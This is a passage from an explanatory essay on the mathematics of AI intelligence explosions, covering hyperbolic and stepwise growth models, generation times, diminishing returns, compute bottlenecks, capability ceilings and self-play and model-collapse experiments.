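where 0.173 is the growth rate that doubles x in four years. Combining the two equations gives

rate of change of c = 0.087(c² − 1) + R.

As c becomes large, the c² term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic, like population in von Foerster's model. The time to reach infinity depends on the spending rate, R. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff gave times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. With a budget a hundred times smaller, growth therefore takes less than five times as long to reach infinity, and it does so in a finite time under any steady budget.

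Solomonoff did not take this literally either. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11 years of the middle case.

Ord retells the model in a simpler form. Suppose AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

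2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each needed one and a half times as much as the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the series would end at eight years. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years and there would be no end date.

The research behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which implies about 14 per cent more work for each doubling if a doubling took two years. That would move the end date only from 4 years to 4.7, so the growing difficulty of research does not rule out a singularity in this model. The assumption that a chip factory could one day produce a new generation in an afternoon is more doubtful.

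In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. He soon thought this too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions, with computers and people adding to knowledge together. He found that knowledge grows exponentially if computing power rises in proportion to it, but was surprised to find that it becomes infinite in a finite time if computing power rises with its square.

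The same contrast appears in Ord's version with separate generations of machines. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the development times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the speeds instead rise as squares, to 4, 9 and 16 times the first, the total is about 3.3 years, so the loop can finish even when speed does not rise exponentially.

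Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then looked for growth between the exponential and the singular. For any r above 1, however slightly, the solution still reached infinity in finite time, only later. When the rate of change was A(1 + ln A), the solution was the doubly exponential curve of the opening table, which stays finite at every finite time. Squaring the factor (1 + ln A) made the solution reach infinity in finite time again.

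Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom many people associate with a "technological singularity", preferred the doubly exponential curve. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought long-run data on computing already showed this kind of growth, and he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a double exponential also outgrows a finite world. In the opening table, it rises from 595 after 20 years to about 194 million after 30. Both curves must fail eventually, so the fact that the world is finite does not show which would fit better before then.

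### Faster than exponential, with no end date

Ord gives a general test for the whole family. Suppose the rate of change of A is some function f(A) that never falls to zero. The time to reach infinity is then

t* = ∫ dA/f(A),

taken from the starting value upwards. If the integral is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, A keeps growing forever but is finite on every date.

The equation Ȧ = A ln A is easier to understand in terms of u = ln A, which is roughly proportional to the number of digits in A. The proportional growth rate of A is ln A, so u increases at the rate u and grows exponentially. If time is in years, the number of digits multiplies by ten every 2.3 years indefinitely. For Ȧ = A(ln A)², u increases at the rate u² and follows a hyperbola. Starting from u = 1, u reaches infinity in one year, and so does A.

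The two cases differ by only one extra logarithm, and even A(ln A)^1.01 would be enough for a singularity. Ord therefore calls the region between exponential and singular growth narrow. He can imagine the growth of an economy of AI researchers falling in this region if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, A, because they learn a little from one another. But if they duplicate any work, or if ideas get any harder to find, growth could easily fall outside the region.

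Even so, the region shows that rising growth rates do not imply an approaching singularity. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never reach infinity.

The test also depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, including levels no system has reached. Measuring accelerating returns this year would therefore not be enough to conclude that a singularity lies ahead, and measuring weak returns would not rule one out.

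### Infinity in separate steps

These equations assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In reality, the help comes in steps, because developers have to build a system before they can use it. The volume of a howling microphone also rises in steps. Ord calculates that if the microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each step takes about a tenth of a second. For AI, a step could take months or years.

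Growth in steps gives a different result from continuous growth. If Ȧ = A² and A starts at 1, continuous growth reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead adds A² to its capability once a year, its capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is doubly exponential, but every value is finite. However steep the function f is, capability remains finite after any finite number of finite steps.

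A stepwise loop can therefore reach infinity on a finite date only by completing infinitely many trips before then. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Ord's theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite number.
- The gains, one from each trip, add up to infinity.

If the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability do not, capability passes every finite level before that total time has elapsed. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite sum, only a limited number of cycles fit before any date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed level however many cycles there are.

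The next table shows the total time for a given number of trips when the nth trip lasts 1/2ⁿ years and when it lasts 1/n years. In both cases the length of each trip shrinks towards zero.

| Trips completed | Years taken if T = 1/2ⁿ | Years taken if T = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 100 | just under 1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 1 | 14.4 |
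| no end of trips | 1 | no limit |

In the 1/n column, the third and fourth trips together take more than half a year. So do the next four, the next eight, and the next sixteen. This pattern continues, so the total time grows without limit, though very slowly.

If each trip adds 1 to capability, the first loop reaches infinity after exactly one year, while the second grows almost exponentially. Larger gains would not make the second loop reach infinity in a finite time, because the theorem requires both conditions to hold.

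Ord illustrates this with an extreme pair of loops, of which only the second is singular. The first takes 1/n years for its nth trip and multiplies A by 2^A each time. The second takes 1/n^1.01 years for its nth trip and adds just 1/n to A.

The label can mean little in practice, as this pair shows. If both loops start at 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits after four trips, or just over two years. The second reaches only about 70 after 50 years, and takes another half century to reach infinity. The loop without a singularity would be far more alarming to live with. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

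### Why doubling time is not enough

Reports on AI progress often give a doubling time, and it is tempting to treat a shrinking doubling time as a shrinking generation time. Ord's formula for the doubling time during one trip is

D = T/log₂(gain),

where the gain is the factor by which capability rises. A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. The formula mixes how long a trip takes with how much it achieves, and the theorem depends on keeping them apart.

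Suppose that a laboratory releases a new system every year and that each system's capability is the square of the last one's.

| Year | Capability at the end | Gain | Doublings in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2-fold | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 16 | 4-fold | 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 256 | 16-fold | 4 | 3 months |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256-fold | 8 | 1.5 months |

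The doubling time halves each year but stays constant within the year, so each year contains twice as many doublings as the one before. The generation time does not change, so there is no singularity at any time. A forecaster might predict infinite growth by the end of the second year by mistakenly assuming that each doubling time applies to only one doubling, because the times would then add up to two years.

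A doubling time that falls towards zero shows that growth is faster than exponential, but only the generation time shows whether a stepwise loop could reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own code in seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system. An agent that kept redesigning its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably find some improvements and then run out.

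Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the one before. The first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the previous one, down to a minimum of one month.

| Generation | Time taken | Finished in month | Capability | Growth at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5-fold a year |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 | 2.3 | 2.3-fold a year |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 | 3.4 | 5.1-fold a year |
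| 4 | 1.5 months | 22.5 | 5.1 | 26-fold a year |
| 5 | 1 month | 23.5 | 7.6 | 130-fold a year |
| 6 and later | 1 month each | one a month | 1.5 times the last | 130-fold a year |

Without the floor, the generation times would add up to 24 months, at which point capability would be infinite. With the floor, capability in month 24 is 7.6. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the first four generations would be wrong about month 24 but right to expect extraordinary growth, since capability would be close to 1,000 a year later.

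Growth in this example passes from acceleration to a fast exponential, and Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. Before it begins, human researchers produce exponential progress at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches some ceiling.

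Once cycle time reaches its floor, growth depends on how much each generation adds. If every generation adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If every generation adds the same absolute amount, growth becomes linear. The floor limits the rate of growth, much as Burtsev's fixed delay limits how fast a lead can grow, but it does not limit how high capability can eventually go.

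### One set of results, several curves

All of these shapes depend on how we measure capability. In chess, for example, players' strengths are usually given as Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
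| 0 | 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Over the same games, the lead in Elo points grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the expected score levels off. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, and Ord notes that papers describing chess programs as improving "only" linearly could equally well have said exponentially. So anyone who claims that AI progress is faster than exponential has to say which scale they are using and give some reason for preferring it to its logarithm.

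Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between Elo and odds would not change the conclusion. But the conclusion can change if one measure has a maximum and the other does not.

Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks of a certain kind, and its success rate rises by two percentage points a year. Engineers might instead record the average number of tasks per failure.

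| Year | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the hyperbola 50/(5 − t) exactly, so it reaches infinity after five years. The only thing that happens then is that the system stops making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way people measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it.

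The caution applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ord considers it similar to the average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's set, whatever their length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, which those tasks do not test. It would also not necessarily speed up the loop, because a system that can work for a year without a mistake may still take a year to build its successor.

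## What weakens the loop as capability grows

In the equations for singular growth, the loop stays equally strong however capable AI becomes. In practice its strength would probably change. It can weaken when the easy discoveries run out, when one part of the work fails to speed up with the rest, or when a technology nears a physical limit.

People often use "negative feedback" for all of these and for deliberate regulation, but the four work differently. In the table, A is capability, k sets the speed and K is a fixed upper limit.

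| What slows growth | Small example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Ȧ = kA^0.5 | Growth slows but never stops |
| A bottleneck | A tenth of the work stays at human speed | Research becomes at most ten times faster |
| A ceiling | Ȧ = kA(1 − A/K) | Capability levels off at K |
| A regulator with a target | Each year, halve the gap between the growth rate and 4% | Growth settles at 4% |

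Only the regulator corrects errors in Wiener's sense, because only it compares what is happening with a goal. It also works in both directions. If capability is growing by 12 per cent a year, the regulator in the table brings growth down to 8, 6 and then 5 per cent. If capability has stopped growing, the same rule raises growth to 2, 3 and then 3.5 per cent. Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and ceilings never speed up progress that is too slow, and nobody chose the level at which they take effect.

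Feedback stays positive under diminishing returns, since a lead in capability still grows when the exponent is 0.5. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this mathematical form can never stop growth.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Diminishing returns appear as β in the Jones equation and as the hardness of the frontier in Burtsev's. Measuring them requires a long record of research effort and results, which older technologies have and AI mostly lacks. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising and research productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of people working on it.

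The table's figures come from Bloom and colleagues (2017), an earlier version of the paper. The ranges for crops reflect two ways of counting research. The last column, 1/β, is the return on research in their equation. If a technology supplied its own researchers, as AI software might, this return would have to exceed one for growth to accelerate.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve | β | Return on research |
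|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 years | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 years | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 11–21 years | 3.7–6.8 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Sales of US companies, over three decades | 11.1% | 6 years | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell at similar yearly rates for chips and corn, but chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, while the figures for corn imply that yields grew by only about 1.4 per cent. A doubling of chip density therefore made further percentage gains only about a seventh harder, whereas a doubling of corn yields would make them more than twenty times harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast for chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

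The chip result doesn't depend much on the method of converting research spending into numbers of researchers. The *Online Appendix* (2019) uses two other adjustments for wages, which reduce the yearly decline to between 5.6 and 5.8 per cent and leave β at 0.2.

Ideas do not get harder to find in every field or period. Research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 per cent a year on one of the two measures. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, compared with just over one year in 2006.

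Percentage growth is the right measure for a feedback loop, because a loop accelerates only if percentage gains grow. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to using exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling took many more people than the first. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

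### Estimates for software and AI

If AI algorithms behaved like chips, a fully automated research loop would easily pass the threshold. If they behaved like corn, it would not come close. Researchers estimate where AI falls by comparing two growth rates. When algorithms improve at a steady rate while research effort grows steadily, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty. The return on research is then

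growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort,

where a threefold yearly increase counts as a growth rate of ln 3.

Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The next table shows the return each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year, as they assume, and if it only doubled. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

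| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort triples | Return if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, a 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

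The estimated returns range from 0.4 to 3.3, with the threshold well inside that range. One reason the range is so wide is that nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually calculate how much a model should have improved from extra computing power and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms, so an error in the calculation also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. The laboratories have also published little about the computing power behind models released since 2024. Their staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the laboratories spend on running AI systems as researchers.

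Earlier studies were similarly cautious. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns might be high enough for a singularity, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same survey, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for the narrower conclusion that, on past trends, progress in software and AI algorithms would not sustain its own acceleration with a fixed human staff.

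More recent estimates are higher. In the September 2026 version of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues report central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Because all three are above one, they are some evidence that diminishing returns alone would not stop a fully automated loop. But Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models simplified. The estimates also describe what human researchers achieved while their laboratories were getting more computing power.

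### When one part of the work stays slow

A bottleneck can weaken the loop even if ideas never get harder to find. Suppose a research project needs 100 days of work, 90 of which AI can do. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it is at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| AI's speed on its part of the work | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up | Effect of making AI 1% faster |
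|---|---|---|---|
| The same as people | 100 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 times as fast | 19 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.08% |
| Instant | 10 | 10 | none |

The last column, the elasticity of research speed with respect to AI's speed, matters most for the loop. It falls from 0.9 towards zero, so each improvement in AI does less to bring about the next. But the feedback stays positive, because faster AI never slows research down.

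The limit of ten assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. A laboratory might instead do more of what AI does cheaply, for example by running many rough simulations in place of some careful human analysis. In the kind of model Tadepalli uses, the maximum speed-up is

(1/h)^(1/(1 − s)),

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and s measures how well tasks can replace one another. With h = 0.1 and s = 0, this gives ten. With s = 0.6, it gives about 300. Anyone who quotes the limit of ten is therefore also assuming that nothing can stand in for the remaining tenth.

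Human judgement is an obvious candidate for that tenth. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. The studies they cite give mixed evidence on how much AI lacks it. In one, people rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with those from human researchers, while another found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The futurist Ramez Naam, who doubts that self-improvement will lead to a runaway explosion, wrote in 2026 that AI research tools still need skilled people to set a direction and get them back on track. This bottleneck could shrink as models improve, because judgement is itself a capability.

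A shortage of data could also hold the loop back, although researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on new data. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite argues that most algorithmic improvements make existing data go further, which would ease the shortage. Another author argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of pretraining data probably helps only once, but later stages of training use tasks and exercises that people design, and AI might help produce more of them.

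Finally, ideas have to be tested. Ashby's noisy vacuum tube could produce endless ideas, and an AI system can produce better ones just as easily. Suppose that one idea in 50 improves a model, and a laboratory has the computing power to test 100 ideas a month. It finds two improvements a month, whether the AI proposes 1,000 ideas or a million. If the AI gets better at choosing which ideas to test, so that one in 25 works, the laboratory finds four. More thinking can therefore make up for scarce tests only by improving the choice of what to test.

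Some results are much easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to test. Naam expects superhuman ability in areas such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world.

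### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Experiments already use much of the laboratories' computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research and development computing for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a millionfold without any new chips, they would all have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

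Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

The threshold is again one. Above it, extra labour can keep raising research output even when computing power is fixed. Below it, output has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as progress continued. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

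They collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. They then analysed the data in two ways:

- In the first model, what matters is the amount of computing power. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so if computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much per employee. Labour and computing power replace each other easily.
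- In the second model, what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. The estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The same history can support both results because computing became much cheaper while the leading models became much larger. If the price of computing halves but the largest model needs ten times as much computing, an experiment at that size costs five times as much.

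The second estimate also rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a laboratory divided its computing power, for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that research used a third as much computing as training at every firm in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. Their wage figures are also partly guesses from job advertisements.

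The first estimate depends heavily on how computing prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Even a perfect measurement would be limited to laboratories that employed people, and AI could multiply research labour far beyond anything in the data.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

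The limit that chips place on experiments also depends heavily on how small an informative experiment can be. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict what will happen at full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ratio raises the limit only once, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could keep raising it.

Training may also need more computing power before better algorithms pay off. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

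capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then adds nothing. Some evidence does suggest that recent algorithms help large models more than small ones. But this may be because laboratories expected to have more computing power every year, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that suit a fixed supply.

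### A growth spurt

A growth spurt, in which AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, ends because the other process becomes a bottleneck. In the equation that Cunningham and colleagues give, the two computing costs add up. If the efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A 1 per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by A/A₂ per cent, where A/A₂ is that process's share of the total resources used.

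In the next table, A₁ stays at 2 and AI improves only A₂. The illustrative growth rate of A₂ is 20 per cent a year multiplied by A³, so better AI considerably speeds up work on A₂.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Second process's share of the cost | Yearly growth rate of A₂ | Yearly growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 25% | 68% | 17% |
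| 20 | 1.82 | 9% | 120% | 11% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 1% | 155% | 1.5% |

Overall growth rises from 10 to 17 per cent a year, then almost stops, while the second process improves faster than ever. A laboratory that tracked only that process would report continuing acceleration. Overall growth would recover only if AI started improving the first process as well, which could produce another spurt.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has little room left. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

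### Four kinds of ceiling

The usual equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation,

Ȧ = kA(1 − A/K).

While A is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The table compares exponential growth that doubles A every year with logistic growth that has the same k and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
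|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two columns differ by only 3 per cent, so an observer can learn almost nothing from the early part of the curve about where the ceiling is.

A small lead in capability, d, changes at the rate k(1 − 2A/K)d. The lead grows until capability, A, reaches half the ceiling, K, and then shrinks as the feedback changes from positive to negative. Past that point the ceiling reduces differences as a regulator would, but its level depends on the limits of a method or a material and may be far above or below the level that people would choose.

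Ord lists several such limits, which fall mainly into four kinds:

- Algorithms: even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program running on the same computing power.
- Hardware: even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Data: some knowledge is missing from any training data that developers could collect in time, including skills that people can't put into words.
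- Intelligence itself: a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, could still lose an unfair game, and could not predict every chaotic system.

Capability levels off at the first limit it reaches. Developers can raise some limits by switching to a different kind of algorithm or chip, but not the limits of intelligence itself. Ord also thinks progress could stall before reaching any of these limits, because of flaws in the AI that started the process or because successive systems become too large and complex to improve. He criticises writers who tacitly assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and who then reason about the result as if it were all-knowing.

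### How much room is left

People who expect rapid growth can accept that there is a ceiling and reply that it may be far away. Consider a hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000:

Ȧ = 0.1A²(1 − A/1,000).

With a ceiling of 1,000, capability takes nine years to rise from 1 to 10 and then only 13 months to rise from 10 to 990. It passes 500 just 25 days later than it would with no ceiling. The ceiling limits how high capability eventually goes but barely slows the rise before then. For a self-accelerating process, the height of the ceiling therefore matters most, and nobody has measured whether it is closer to 2 or to 1,000 for AI.

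Thorstad objects that one slow component can hold up a whole process. Those who expect rapid growth can similarly reply that this objection is strongest if the slow component stays the same. If each new model halves the share of tasks that only people can do, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the maximum speed-up under the simple rule rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Chan and colleagues report indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

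This reply works better for human labour than for computing power. Tadepalli's model of such a moving bottleneck leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether such shortages could stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But ten years at that pace would multiply computing power about 150,000-fold, and they warn that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the expansion before then.

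## Experiments on AI systems that learn from or rewrite their own outputs

Nobody has measured the loop gain of a large AI laboratory, and researchers can't rerun its last three years without the feedback loop to see what difference it made. Small loops are easier to study. Researchers can have a program play against itself, train a model on its own text, or let an agent edit its own code, and record the result of each cycle.

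A system shows recursive gain when improving it also makes it better at making the next improvement. Scores rise in many of these experiments, at least at first, but that alone does not show recursive gain, just as an editor can improve a manuscript ten times without becoming a better editor. To test for it, researchers can give the old and new versions the same starting point and the same budget, and let each look for improvements. The gain is recursive only if the new version gets further.

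A system can pass this test without runaway growth, because the next improvements may be so much harder to find that the gains still shrink. In Burtsev's terms, passing shows that the recursive gain is above zero, but not that the reproduction number is above one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, warns that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. It reports that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

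### Self-play with an exact referee

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from its rules alone. A neural network suggested moves and estimated which side was winning. A search program used these estimates to look several moves ahead, so it usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

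This loop passes the test in a narrow sense, because a stronger network produced better training material for its successor. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. But the loop did not produce runaway growth. The program's Elo rating rose steeply at first and then flattened, so its odds of winning had stopped growing exponentially.

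The rules of Go supplied the corrective feedback. They determine the winner of every finished game, so training discourages habits that lose games, however strongly the network had favoured them. The rules also limited what the loop could improve. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview, makes this point about AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess and shogi. People had fixed its rules, reward, training procedure and evaluation, so it could get better at games but could not change how it learned.

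### How a loop without a referee loses rare things

A language model can also learn from its own output with nothing to check the result. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text from the one before. When they gave the ninth model a passage about medieval church architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

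The damage begins with rare words, facts and styles, which are the tails of the distribution. Suppose each model writes 100,000 words, and the next model uses every word exactly as often as it appears in that text.

1. A word that people use once in 100,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first model's text at all.
2. If it doesn't appear, the second model gives it a probability of zero.
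3. The second model therefore never writes the word, and no later model can learn it.
4. If the word does appear, it faces a similar risk in the next generation.

The table shows the chance that a word has vanished after a given number of generations.

| Uses per 100,000 words at the start | 1 generation | 5 generations | 10 generations | 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
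| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2% |

The models in this example have no bias against rare words. On average, each model reproduces every word at its frequency in the training data, so the loop gain is exactly one. Each generation inherits the previous generation's chance deviations in full and adds its own. A word's frequency can drift up or down, but a word that reaches zero can't return, so variety can only fall. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the distribution perfectly and their training is imperfect.

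*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the old data. In Shumailov's main experiments, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each generation's output to a pool that still contained the original data. They calculated the effect exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data.

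If e is the average squared error of the first model, replacing the data adds e in every generation, so the error after n generations is ne. In the growing pool, the nth generation's data make up only 1/n of the total. Their noise therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/n as much and adds at most e/n² to the squared error:

total ≤ e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = eπ²/6 ≈ 1.64e.

| Generations | Error if new data replace the old | Largest error if new data join the old |
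|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Without end | no limit | 1.64 |

The same contrast appeared in experiments on both language models and image models. Developers rarely delete all the human writing that predates the latest model, so ordinary practice is closer to adding data than to replacing it. A complete collapse of future models is therefore less likely than some accounts of Shumailov's result suggest.

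In the growing pool, the error levels off but does not shrink, because old errors stay at full size and only new ones get smaller. Keeping a fixed share of original data in every round does correct errors. If that share is a tenth, each model in the simple case inherits only about nine tenths of the previous model's deviation, a loop gain of 0.9. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original text. However, this correction only pulls the model back towards what it could have learned from the original data.

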